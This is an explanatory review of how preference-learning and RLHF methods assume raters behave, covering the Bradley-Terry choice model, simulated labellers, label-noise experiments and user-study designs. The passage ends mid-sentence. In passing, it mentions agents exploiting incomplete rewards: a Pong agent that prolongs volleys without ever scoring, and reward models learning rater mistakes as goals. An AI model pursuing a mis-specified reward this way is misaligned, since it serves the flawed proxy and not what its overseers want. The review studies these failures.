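# Designing user studies to test whether people can give the feedback that preference-learning methods need

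## What do preference-learning methods assume about the people who teach them?

Preference-learning methods infer what people want from their feedback and train an AI system to provide it, instead of using a hand-written goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) receives a number after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that assigns the numbers, the reward function, defines the goal. This rule is easy to write for a game with a score, but for cleaning a table or answering a question helpfully, a short rule tends to leave out something people care about, and the agent learns to follow the incomplete rule. In preference learning, the people who give feedback are called raters. Most often, a rater compares two clips of behaviour, or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one.

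Researchers have trained game-playing agents and robots this way, and companies use it on language models, the programs behind chat assistants. For language models, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) call it a central framework for aligning such models with human preferences.

Preference-learning methods all make assumptions about their raters. A feedback premise is one of these assumptions, stated so that a study could refute it. The natural test is a user study, in which people do the rater's job and researchers measure how well they do it. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that Muslimani and Taylor reviewed the literature on agents from 2012 to 2024 and found that researchers had validated fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with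 people other than the authors.

### The training loop

Most later work on agents follows the version of preference learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). One of the paper's tasks was Walker, in which a simulated robot has to learn to move to the right across a screen.

1. The robot acts. Its controller starts with random settings, so the first movements have no purpose.
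2. The program cuts the recorded movement into segments, clips of one to two seconds, and chooses pairs of them to show. Christiano and colleagues kept several copies of the learned reward and chose the pairs on which the copies disagreed most.
3. A rater watches both segments and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The program throws away the "can't tell" answers and stores the rest as labels.
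4. The program fits a reward model, a neural network that estimates the rater's reward function. It gives every step of movement a number, and fitting adjusts the numbers until the segments that raters preferred tend to have the higher totals.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot to collect as much of this estimated reward as it can.
6. The robot now moves differently, so there are new segments to compare, and the cycle starts again.

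Collecting comparisons throughout training matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. One agent for the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up the same volley indefinitely.

The raters in step 3 were mostly contractors, and they were told what to prefer. For Walker, they were instructed to prefer the clip in which the centre of the robot moved to the right, and to break ties by how high the centre was. The reward model therefore learned from the contractors' judgments of which clip better met the researchers' goal, not from their own preferences.

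The loop has the same basic structure for a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chat assistants. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to various prompts, and the company trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The model then produced several answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model learned to predict the rankings. It gave each whole answer a single score, whereas Walker's reward model scored every step. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers that scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that had imitated the contractors.

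Liu and colleagues give a simple example of a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the information may be out of date, and the rater prefers the second answer. The record shows only which answer the rater preferred, so the reward model has to infer from thousands of other comparisons whether the rater chose it for the correct name, the caveat or the length.

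The feedback loop for language models is also slower. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert describes companies buying comparisons from outside vendors in weekly batches, typically under six-week contracts. The companies try to collect comparisons on answers from the current family of models because each model makes different mistakes. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they still assume the same link between a choice and a difference in reward, as Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*.

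Besides comparisons, methods can learn from ratings, demonstrations, corrections and stops. A rating is a score for a single behaviour, such as three out of five. In a demonstration, the person performs the task and the system learns from the example. A correction changes what the system is doing, as when someone pushes a robot's arm onto a better path. Stopping the system implies that whatever it was about to do was worse than doing nothing. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one formula can cover many of these types by treating each as a choice from a set of options, even when the person never sees the set. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over "carry on". *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stopping in the same way.

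### The assumed rule of choice

Step 4 of the loop needs a rule that connects rewards, which nobody can observe, to choices, which everybody can. Nearly always it is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of two options, the chance that a rater picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta \ge 0$ sets how closely choices track the reward difference. When $\beta$ is zero, the rater chooses at random, and as it grows, the rater comes closer to always picking the better option. For a segment, $r$ is usually the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the segment, though some methods use regret, which measures how far the decisions in the segment fall short of the best possible ones.

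Suppose A is worth one point more than B and $\beta$ is 1. Then $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and the chance of picking A is 1/1.37, or 73%. If $\beta$ is one half, the chance is 62%. If $\beta$ is 1 but the gap is only 0.1 points, the chance is 52.5%, which is hard to tell from a coin toss. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

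Under the formula, raters make fewer mistakes as the gap grows and none when it is very large. Real raters sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted chance of a correct answer at 95%.

The other feature is that $\beta$ and the rewards appear only as a product. A careful rater who sees a small difference and a careless rater who sees a large one can therefore produce the same choice percentages, so $\beta$ can't be estimated from choices alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating it requires a calibration reward function, meaning one the researcher already knows. Many methods avoid the problem by setting $\beta$ to 1 for everybody.

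### Five premises that a study could refute

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) states the field's starting assumption that a hidden reward function shapes people's preferences, or that people can at least reasonably be modeled as if one did. Applied to the preference-learning loop, this assumption divides into five narrower claims.

1. Raters see and understand what matters. A rater can reward only what shows up on the screen. The original simulated robot tasks penalised large torques, the twisting forces in the joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because nobody can see a torque in a video. They also told contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips of it. With language models the obstacle is often the prompt: Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the users' prompts and could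 misread what a user wanted. The claim fails if raters who know the goal regularly choose the worse option because they missed or misread the difference.

2. Raters' choices follow the assumed rule. They should pick the better option more often than not, err less as the gap widens, and weigh a clip as the formula does, for instance by its total and not by its last half-second. A study can refute this by showing participants pairs with known gaps and plotting how often they choose the better one.

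3. Raters' preferences are stable. The reward model is a single function, fitted to every label at once, so the method treats a label from the first minute and one from the third hour as evidence about the same wishes. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave running feedback on agents in three games, and stretches of nearly identical behaviour drew very different feedback at different moments. The simplest test is to ask the same rater the same question twice.

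4. Raters can give enough labels in the time available. Raters get tired, take breaks and answer at uneven speeds while the system goes on training. One contractor who strayed from the usual schedule was enough to make a simulated robot's progress irregular in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. Here the thing to measure is the number of usable labels per hour, and whether it covers what the algorithm needs.

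5. All of this still holds once the system has become good. As Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, observe, raters in this kind of training don't work through a fixed set of questions. The questions come from the system itself and change as it learns. Early on, one Walker falls over and the other doesn't. Later both walk, and the gap between them may be nearer 0.1 than 1. By the analysis of Xing, the number of labels needed to tell which of two options is better grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap ten times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as many. A study that shows participants only clips from a clumsy early system leaves this claim untested.

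### "Humans are not Boltzmann distributions"

The formula above is also called Boltzmann-rational choice, after a distribution in physics with the same mathematical form. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) criticized it in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, a position paper with no experiment. They argued that researchers model raters as noisy but unbiased, and as all alike, when feedback is personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task almost perfectly, while a novice can only judge someone else's attempt. A doctor will probably check a medical system's advice more carefully than a phone owner checks an assistant's. Raters' energy, motivation and knowledge also change during a session, and most models of the rater don't account for these changes.

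The paper offers 18 research questions but no formula to replace the simple rule. It acknowledges that the rule is still used because it keeps learning tractable, and that a more realistic model of people will likely make training harder. There was also little data to draw on. Kaufmann and colleagues, writing about the same gap, list fatigue, distraction, misunderstanding and "straightlining" (pressing the same button whatever appears) as likely problems, and knew of no earlier study that had measured fatigue in this setting.

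Jeon and colleagues defend the Boltzmann rule by deriving it from a weak premise: if we know only that a person's choice falls, on average, within some margin of the best, the rule is the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions. But the rule is an implausible description of a tired contractor because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes, someone who followed it exactly would have to know the exact value of every option, with randomness entering only afterwards.

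The more practical defence is that a wrong model can still be useful. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people with known systematic biases and also ran a user study. In both, fitting the rationality parameter to the feedback gave better reward estimates than using the default value, even though the feedback did not follow the Boltzmann rule. So showing that people depart from the rule, which few doubt, reveals little about whether the learned reward will be accurate. A useful study measures how far and in which direction people depart from it, and whether the reward model is wrong as a result.

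### Why the algorithm cannot tell an error from a wish

The reward model learns from pairs of options and the winner in each. These data don't record why people chose the winner, so if a method makes a false assumption about how people choose, the reward model learns from their choices as if the assumption were true.

In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animated clips of robot behaviour, with each clip's score under the task's official reward function displayed as a tiebreaker. For some pairs, most of them chose the lower-scoring clip, even though they could see the scores, because the other looked clumsy or indirect. These choices were mistakes if the goal is to maximise the official score, but corrections to the official function if the goal is a robot that people are happy to watch. The paper takes the second view, but the labels would be the same either way. Disagreement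 between raters is similarly ambiguous. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues, but we can't tell from that figure how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from taste.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that, in general, people's preferences can't be inferred from their behaviour alone. They describe a person as two parts: a reward function, and a "planner" that turns the reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. Someone who always takes the left-hand path might want to go left and be good at getting what they want, want to go right and be reliably bad at it, or want nothing and go left out of habit. All three accounts fit every observation, so watching for longer doesn't help. Choosing the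 simplest explanation doesn't help either, because for any sensible account of a person there is another of about equal complexity with exactly the opposite reward function. Inferring preferences therefore requires an assumption about people that comes from somewhere other than their behaviour.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people don't reliably choose the option they like less, since its rationality parameter $\beta$ can't be negative. As a result, the reward model learns any mistake that raters make consistently as a preference.

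Random mistakes also do harm if the method assumes raters are more reliable than they are. Suppose A is truly two points better than B, and the rater picks B by accident. That one mistake multiplies the odds of the mirror-image reward function, in which B is two points better, relative to the true one. The factor is about 7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 400 when $\beta$ is 3. This is why Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating a person's rationality hurts much more than underestimating it, and why they advise erring on the low side.

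Preference learning can rank answers wrongly even when most raters choose the better answer in every pair. A comparison can be hard because the two options are close in value or, as Xing points out, because an important difference is hard to notice. Both lead to choices near 50–50, which the Bradley-Terry model treats as small differences in reward. Suppose answers A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 52.5% of the time. They prefer B to C 62% of the time because C's flaw is obvious next to B, but they prefer A to C only 52.5% of the time because the flaw is easy to miss next to A. A Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of these comparisons gives B the highest score, ahead of A, because B's one clear win counts for more than A's two narrow ones. Collecting more labels of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty without correcting the ranking.

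Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of different language models, show signs of such inconsistency. Xing found circular patterns in these votes that are too large to be sampling noise and that no single scale of reward can reproduce. Uneven attention would produce these patterns, but a mixture of voters with different tastes might too.

Any error in the reward model carries over to the system, because step 5 of the loop trains the system to seek whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. To separate people's mistakes from what they want, a study has to collect something besides choices. Response times are one candidate. In a second dataset, on perceptual judgements, Xing found that response times carried information that single answers lacked about the size of the gap between options. Ghosal and colleagues used a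 more direct method, giving people a known reward function to judge by so that any departure from it counted as error.

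## Can simulated feedback replace a user study?

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* that most researchers who build preference-learning methods for agents don't use human raters. These researchers take a task that already has a reward function, hide the function from the agent, and have a program use it to answer the comparison questions. The program, called a simulated labeller, adds up the rewards in each of two segments and picks the segment with the higher total. If one segment earned 14.1 points and the other 14.0, it picks the first, even if no person could see a difference between them.

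Researchers simulate feedback mainly because human feedback is expensive. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, needed 1 to 1.5 hours of a participant's time for each task, even though they chose tasks that an agent can learn from 40 or 48 comparisons. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained 540 agents on at least 1,000 comparisons each for a single table of results. Few laboratories could pay people to make half a million comparisons. A simulated labeller also behaves the same way in every laboratory, so researchers can compare two algorithms under equal conditions.

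Simulation also makes scoring easy. Since the researchers know the true reward function, they can compute a normalised return, which is the reward collected by the agent that learned from comparisons divided by the reward collected by an agent trained directly on the true function. A value of 1.0 means that the two agents collected the same reward.

Simulated feedback depends on somebody having already written the reward function. *Decomposition and Foresight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that no simulated labeller exists for a real-world problem that is still unsolved. Researchers therefore have to test on tasks that don't need preference learning and hope that the results carry over.

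### Programming the mistakes

The simplest simulated labeller never makes a mistake. In 2021 Lee, Smith and colleagues released *B-Pref*, a benchmark that includes this labeller, which they called the oracle, and five error-prone ones.

| Labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality parameter of 1 |
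| Mistake | Answers like the oracle, then flips 10% of its answers at random |
| Skip | Gives no answer when both segments score below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

The myopic labeller gives a step ten steps before the end of a clip about a third as much weight as the last one. The benchmark used two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, and it changed the oracle in one way at a time to isolate the effect of each error. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that each of these labellers, on its own, might not match a real person. Even so, algorithms that learned well from the oracle did poorly with the error-prone labellers.

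The list was written with robots in mind. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) drops three of the labellers as unrealistic for text, because people don't usually judge an answer by its last lines, and annotation schemes for text rarely allow ties or skipped questions.

Another weakness of the "mistake" labeller is that it errs as often when one robot has fallen over as when both are walking almost identically. Li and colleagues instead made errors depend on the content of the clips. In one version, the labeller is more likely to err when two clips are similar. In another, errors depend on how much the clips differ in joint torque, on the theory that strong torques make a movement look unstable. A third version gives wrong answers on the pairs that the reward model is least able to separate, and hybrid versions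 combine these patterns.

They tested the labellers mainly on RIME, an algorithm designed to cope with wrong labels. RIME treats a label as suspect if it clashes with the reward model's prediction. This catches random errors fairly well, since they often fall on pairs where the model is confident. It works much less well when the errors fall on pairs where the model is uncertain. With 40% of labels wrong, a simulated cheetah earned an average return of 309 when the errors were random, and 2 when they fell on the pairs that the reward model scored closest together.

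Results on other tasks were less clear. Li and colleagues report that when 10% of labels were wrong, patterned errors did more damage than random ones in 83% of cases, but they count any lower average as more damage. One such case is a return of 568 against 575, from five runs each, with standard deviations of 168 and 270. On the Walker task with 40% wrong labels, errors between similar clips did less harm than random errors (360 against 120), probably because confusing two nearly equal clips gives the reward model little false information. The results do show that a method's tolerance for random errors is a poor guide to its tolerance for other kinds. In 94% of the cheetah tests, RIME was not the best of the four algorithms, although it is the only one that tries to filter out wrong labels.

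These error patterns are more plausible than a coin toss, but they are still guesses about how people err. Li and colleagues leave it to future user studies to measure how often non-experts make such errors.

### Fifty people for every question

Metcalf and colleagues compared the oracle with people directly. They trained a simulated Walker to stand, walk and run. For each task, one agent learned from people's labels, one from the oracle's, and one from the task's own reward function, which set the upper bound. Training lasted 500,000 steps. In each of ten feedback rounds, 20,000 steps apart, the program chose 200 pairs of clips, and 50 participants judged each pair. They could pick either clip, call a tie or answer that they couldn't tell. The most common answer became the label, and 100 labels from each round were used to train the reward model, 1,000 in all. In total, 2,033 participants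 in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

The table gives the normalised returns from people's labels first and from the oracle's second. The first row comes from a separate experiment, in which agents trained for 20,000 steps after a single round of feedback.

| Stage | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round only | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
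| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The first round gives the cleanest comparison, because the agents had not yet received any feedback and everyone judged the same clips. People's labels gave better results on all three tasks, even though they matched the oracle's only 71% of the time for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Metcalf and colleagues think that ties explain the advantage. Early clips show a robot flailing about, and people often called two clips equal, while the oracle always picked one, however small the difference. Because a label records which clip was preferred but not by how much, the oracle's labels may have led the reward model to learn large differences where there were hardly any.

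The advantage didn't last. Over the period up to the final round, the two kinds of label gave nearly the same returns. After feedback stopped, the agents trained for another 310,000 steps on a fixed reward model, and those trained on people's labels fell behind, most of all at standing.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people can't guide an agent as well once its behaviour comes close to the target, because the clips become too alike. The walking task fits this account, since people's labels matched the oracle's less often in the last two rounds. The standing task fits it badly. Labels there matched the oracle's slightly more often towards the end, and participants increasingly agreed on which clip was better, which would be unexpected if they couldn't tell the clips apart. They may instead have shared an idea of good standing that differed from what the reward function rewarded. Participants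 worked from a description in words that left room for interpretation. The agent that learned to "walk" from their labels, for example, ran, with both feet off the ground at once.

The researchers scored the agents with the same reward function that produced the oracle's answers, which gave agents trained on those answers an advantage. Agents trained on people's labels could score lower because the participants misjudged the clips or because they wanted something slightly different, and the score does not distinguish between these causes.

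This study also probably understates the harm from careless answers, because it puts each question to 50 people, while most preference-learning methods ask one rater or a few. If each participant independently picks the better of two clips 60% of the time, the majority of 50 is right about 90% of the time. Voting doesn't help against a mistake that people share, though. If 60% of participants miss the same detail, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time.

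The study gives some reason to be cautious about agreement between participants. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, just before people's labels began to do worse than the oracle's. Metcalf and colleagues also tried training only on the 100 first-round pairs on which participants agreed most. For walking, this gave a normalised return of 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 pairs picked at random. Keeping only the labels with high agreement would have discarded useful information, perhaps including many of the ties.

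### Does simulation pick the right winner?

A simulated test that overestimates how well an agent will learn from people could still be useful if it ranks algorithms in the right order. Metcalf and colleagues used one algorithm, so their study can't show whether simulated tests do this. Two smaller end-to-end studies with real participants each compared two algorithms.

Muslimani and Taylor tested a way to pretrain the reward model before anyone gives feedback. Their method records an agent moving at random, gives all of this poor behaviour the lowest possible reward, and trains the reward model on it. In simulation, pretraining significantly improved results in 23 of 36 experiments and never made them significantly worse. They then recruited 16 people, who taught agents to swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart, both with and without pretraining. Pretraining again helped on both tasks,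 improving either the final score or the speed of learning, and on the cart task it worked about as well with people as with the simulated labeller.

This is encouraging, but the sample was small and the tasks were easy. Twelve of the 16 participants worked or studied in AI or machine learning. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences by gender, age or education, but only three participants came from outside computer science, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. This problem is common. In their review of 45 preference-learning papers, only 41% of those that tested anyone besides their own authors included non-experts.

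The second study, in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (January 2026), used ratings instead of comparisons. Eight participants each gave 100 ratings to clips from one or both of two simulated robot tasks, Reacher and Hopper, and chose for themselves how many levels the rating scale should have. The researchers trained agents on these ratings with their new algorithm and with an older one. They report five findings:

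1. Participants spread their ratings unevenly, and some used a level for only one clip.
2. They differed in how they used the scale, with anywhere from 4 to 12 levels.
3. They often gave different ratings to clips that earned similar rewards.
4. The new algorithm still learned faster and reached higher returns than the old one on both tasks.
5. It did only slightly worse with people's ratings than with simulated ones.

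A program produced the simulated ratings by sorting the clips into equal-sized levels by their true reward. These ratings were quite unlike the real ones, yet they correctly predicted which algorithm would win. The researchers suggest that the third finding shows people expressing preferences that the task's reward function doesn't capture. Inconsistent rating could equally explain it, since no participant rated the same clip twice. The participants found the work easy (an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7), but they judged a fixed set of clips, so the study doesn't show whether rating gets harder as an agent improves.

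In both studies, the inventors of the winning algorithm ran the test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues set out to compare human and simulated teachers by looking at which segments each chooses and how the resulting agents behave. Their experiment had 18 users, with different people in each condition (a between-subjects design). With so few people per condition, only a large difference would stand out from ordinary variation between individuals.

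### How much error can a method take?

Simulation is most useful for finding out how much of the feedback can be wrong before learning fails, which is hard to test in a user study. A researcher can raise a simulated labeller's error rate step by step and plot the result, but cannot set human participants' error rate to exactly 30%.

Gao and colleagues plotted such curves for language models. They trained a large model on human comparisons to serve as the "true" reward function, used it to label pairs of answers, and corrupted the labels at rates from 5% to 50%. They then trained a smaller language model on the corrupted labels with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model gave a better answer than it had before this training.

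According to the paper's abstract, a rise of 10 percentage points in wrong labels can lower the win rate by 30 points, and later papers repeat this figure. It applies only when the labels are already very bad. Another 10 points of wrong labels lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points when more than 40% of labels are wrong, but by less than 10 points when under 30% are. At 45%, the trained model still beat the version from before training more than half the time. Training made the model worse only at 50%, where the labels are random.

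Some simple arithmetic accounts for the shape of this curve. If a share $n$ of labels is wrong at random, right answers outnumber wrong ones by $1 - 2n$ of the total. That margin is 0.8 at 10% wrong labels, 0.4 at 30% and 0.1 at 45%. As with small reward gaps, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(1-2n)^2}$$

which comes to about 1.6 times as many labels as with perfect feedback at 10%, 6 times at 30% and 100 times at 45%. Random errors therefore make learning slower and more expensive long before they make it impossible.

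People's labels may fall near the bend in the curve. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences on one set of questions differed from experts'. But reading the result off the curve would be risky, because the curve also depends on which labels are wrong.

The evidence seems to conflict on whether the type of labelling error matters. Gao and colleagues compared random flips, Bradley-Terry choices and choices based on a blurred copy of the reward, and found that the rate of errors mattered but the type didn't. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, flipped labels according to the content of the pair, using features such as the length of the answers, and got a very different result. On HH Golden, a dataset in which the better answer is usually much better, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on the original labels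 had a win rate of 87%. With 10% of labels flipped, this fell to 34%, so the model was worse than before training. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, the win rate fell from 67% to 56% with 20% of labels flipped, then rose to 64% with 40% flipped. This rise is hard to explain and suggests that the win rate, which is judged by another language model, is a noisy measure.

The conflict probably comes from how the errors were spread. Under all three error types that Gao and colleagues tried, the better answer is still more likely than not to win each pair, so more data can average the errors out. Xu and colleagues flipped the label on every pair whose features crossed a threshold. Only 10% of all labels were wrong, but these included every label in the affected group, so a model trained on them learns the opposite of the truth about that kind of answer. A standard check could easily miss this,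 because the model with the 34% win rate still picked the better of two test answers 93.5% of the time, down from 98.9%.

Concentrated errors can also be harmless. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, which can interpret images, as the labeller for a task in which an agent balances a pole on a cart. The model's labels were wrong 46% of the time, yet the agent learned to balance the pole reasonably well, with a return of −201. With the same share of random errors, the agent failed completely, with a return of −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where it hardly matters which one the model chose.

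A user study should record which kinds of pairs people judge wrongly and, for each kind, whether they do so more than half the time. An overall error rate, such as 20%, isn't enough to predict whether a method will work despite the errors. Researchers can then build the measured errors into a simulated labeller in place of invented ones.

### When a small modelling error matters

An error curve applies to only one algorithm and one task. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked more generally how far off the learned reward can be when the assumed model of a person is slightly wrong. Their theorems are about demonstrations and don't directly cover comparisons, but comparisons raise the same problem.

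Their first result is discouraging. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they can construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, yet the reward inferred from that person's demonstrations is badly wrong. This person deviates from the model only at the actions that appear in the data. Real people are unlikely to have biases that line up with the dataset in this way.

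The second result rules such cases out by an assumption about how behaviour responds to rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, then making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. The formal version, strong log-concavity, has a constant $c > 0$ that measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour falls off as the reward parameters move away from their best-fitting values. Under this assumption,

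$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred ones. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ differs from the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$, and is zero when they are the same. Halving this difference halves the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in simple grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, using both simulated biases and real people's demonstrations. In these experiments, small modelling errors did not produce large reward errors.

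The guarantee permits large errors if $c$ is tiny, and nobody knows $c$ for real people. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task in which the assumption fails. The bound also covers only the reward parameters, and a small error in the reward can lead to very different actions in a new environment. Finally, the right-hand side is an average over the situations that the person encounters while giving demonstrations. A model of people checked only on easy cases could satisfy the bound there and be far off in the situations where a system needs its feedback.

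## How can feedback be scored when a person's preferences cannot be observed?

Researchers can check a simulated labeller's answers against its known preferences, but they have no separate record of what a real person wants. If a passenger prefers the car that keeps well back from traffic, they have nothing to check that choice against. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) met this problem in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* when they moved from simulated drivers to real ones. In simulation they had compared the learned reward with the true one, but they could not do this for real drivers, because a real driver's reward function is "internal to them".

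Researchers can check feedback against a known answer when raters apply the designers' standards instead of their own, as the contractors who judged Walker did. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this arrangement "extension". OpenAI used it for InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered contractors' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and judged prospective contractors partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' own rankings. A contractor who departs from those rankings has made a mistake or found a gap in the instructions. With a household robot or a personal assistant, the target is what the rater wants, so researchers have to score the feedback indirectly.

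### Giving participants a goal

Researchers can give participants a known reward function, called an assigned reward, and check their answers against it, as Ghosal and colleagues do.

Experimental economists addressed this problem first. Economic theory predicts how prices respond to what buyers want, but researchers cannot observe what buyers want. In *Experimental economics*, Vernon Smith (1976) set out a solution he called induced value theory, in which participants trade a good with no value of its own and the experimenter pays them afterwards for the units they hold. For example, a participant might be able to redeem the first unit for \$3.00, the second for \$2.50 and the third for \$2.00. At a market price of \$2.25, she gains 75 cents on the first unit and 25 cents on the second, but would lose 25 cents on the third, so she should buy two. If $R(q)$ is the total payment for $q$ units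 and $p$ is the price, she does best where $R(q) - pq$ is largest. The experimenter therefore knows her demand at every price without asking about her tastes.

The method assumes that people choosing freely between two otherwise identical options take the one that pays more money. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, also described how this can fail. Thinking and trading take effort, so participants may pass up small profits. Experimenters usually compensate for that effort with a small commission on each trade (5 cents in one pair of experiments). Participants may also care what others earn, so experimenters keep payments private. Experimenters can instead instruct people to act as if the profits were real, without paying them. Smith thought such role-playing could be informative, but that its results were more likely to vary with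 the experimenter, the participants and the complexity of the task.

Preference-learning studies have also given participants a known goal, but have not always paid them according to how well they meet it. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked 36 people to play a mushroom forager. Each mushroom had six features, such as colour, smell and weight, and a reward function gave points for some of them. Participants learned to read these functions and calculate a tastiness score, then compared pairs of mushrooms. Each person answered 30 questions, five for each of six reward functions, and was paid a flat \$16 an hour.

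Twelve participants only picked the better mushroom. Another 12 also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and the last 12 did both and also described in words which features mattered. As in simulation, the descriptions helped the reward model learn from fewer comparisons, especially when only a few features mattered. But participants had the reward function in front of them, so the study mostly tested whether they could apply a formula. They also judged mushrooms for six different goals in one sitting, which is far from expressing a preference.

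*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) assigned goals in ordinary language to 25 participants, who compared paths for two robots. One robot carried coffee across a cluttered table, and participants were to prefer paths that didn't pass over electronics. The other delivered food through a street network, and they were to prefer paths that avoided asphalt, knowing that grass might use more energy. Each participant answered six questions per task with each of three methods for choosing the questions.

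To score the result, the researchers wrote the instructions as a reward function, calculated the true reward $R_i$ and the learned reward $\hat R_i$ for a grid of possible paths, and measured the correlation between them:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(\hat R_i - \bar{\hat R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2 \, \sum_i (\hat R_i - \bar{\hat R})^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the learned reward rises and falls exactly in step with the assigned one. CRED, the new method, reached a median of 0.97 on the table task and 0.78 on the street task. The older methods reached 0.75 and 0.51 on the table task, and 0.57 and 0.38 on the street task.

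Much of the score depends on which questions the program asks, so these figures don't measure only how well people judge. The same people, with the same goal, scored 0.97 with one method and 0.51 with another. The score also depends partly on how the researchers translated their instructions into numbers. In the street task, each metre of asphalt carried a total penalty of 6 points, compared with 3 for grass and 1.1 for concrete. A participant should therefore have accepted a detour over grass up to twice the length of the asphalt road, but the instructions, as Tung and colleagues describe them, did not include this ratio. Someone who avoided asphalt however long the detour would have followed the instructions and still scored below 1. This may partly explain the lower score on the street task, although simulated participants, who knew the exact numbers, also needed more questions there.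 The researchers suggest that a few very low scores on the table task came from people who didn't follow the instructions.

Correlation also ignores scale, so it gives no information about the rationality parameter, and it counts every path in the grid equally. A reward model can correlate well overall and still be wrong about the few paths that a robot would actually take. Regret catches this kind of error. In their simulations, Basu and colleagues found the best behaviour under the learned reward and measured how much true reward it gave up:

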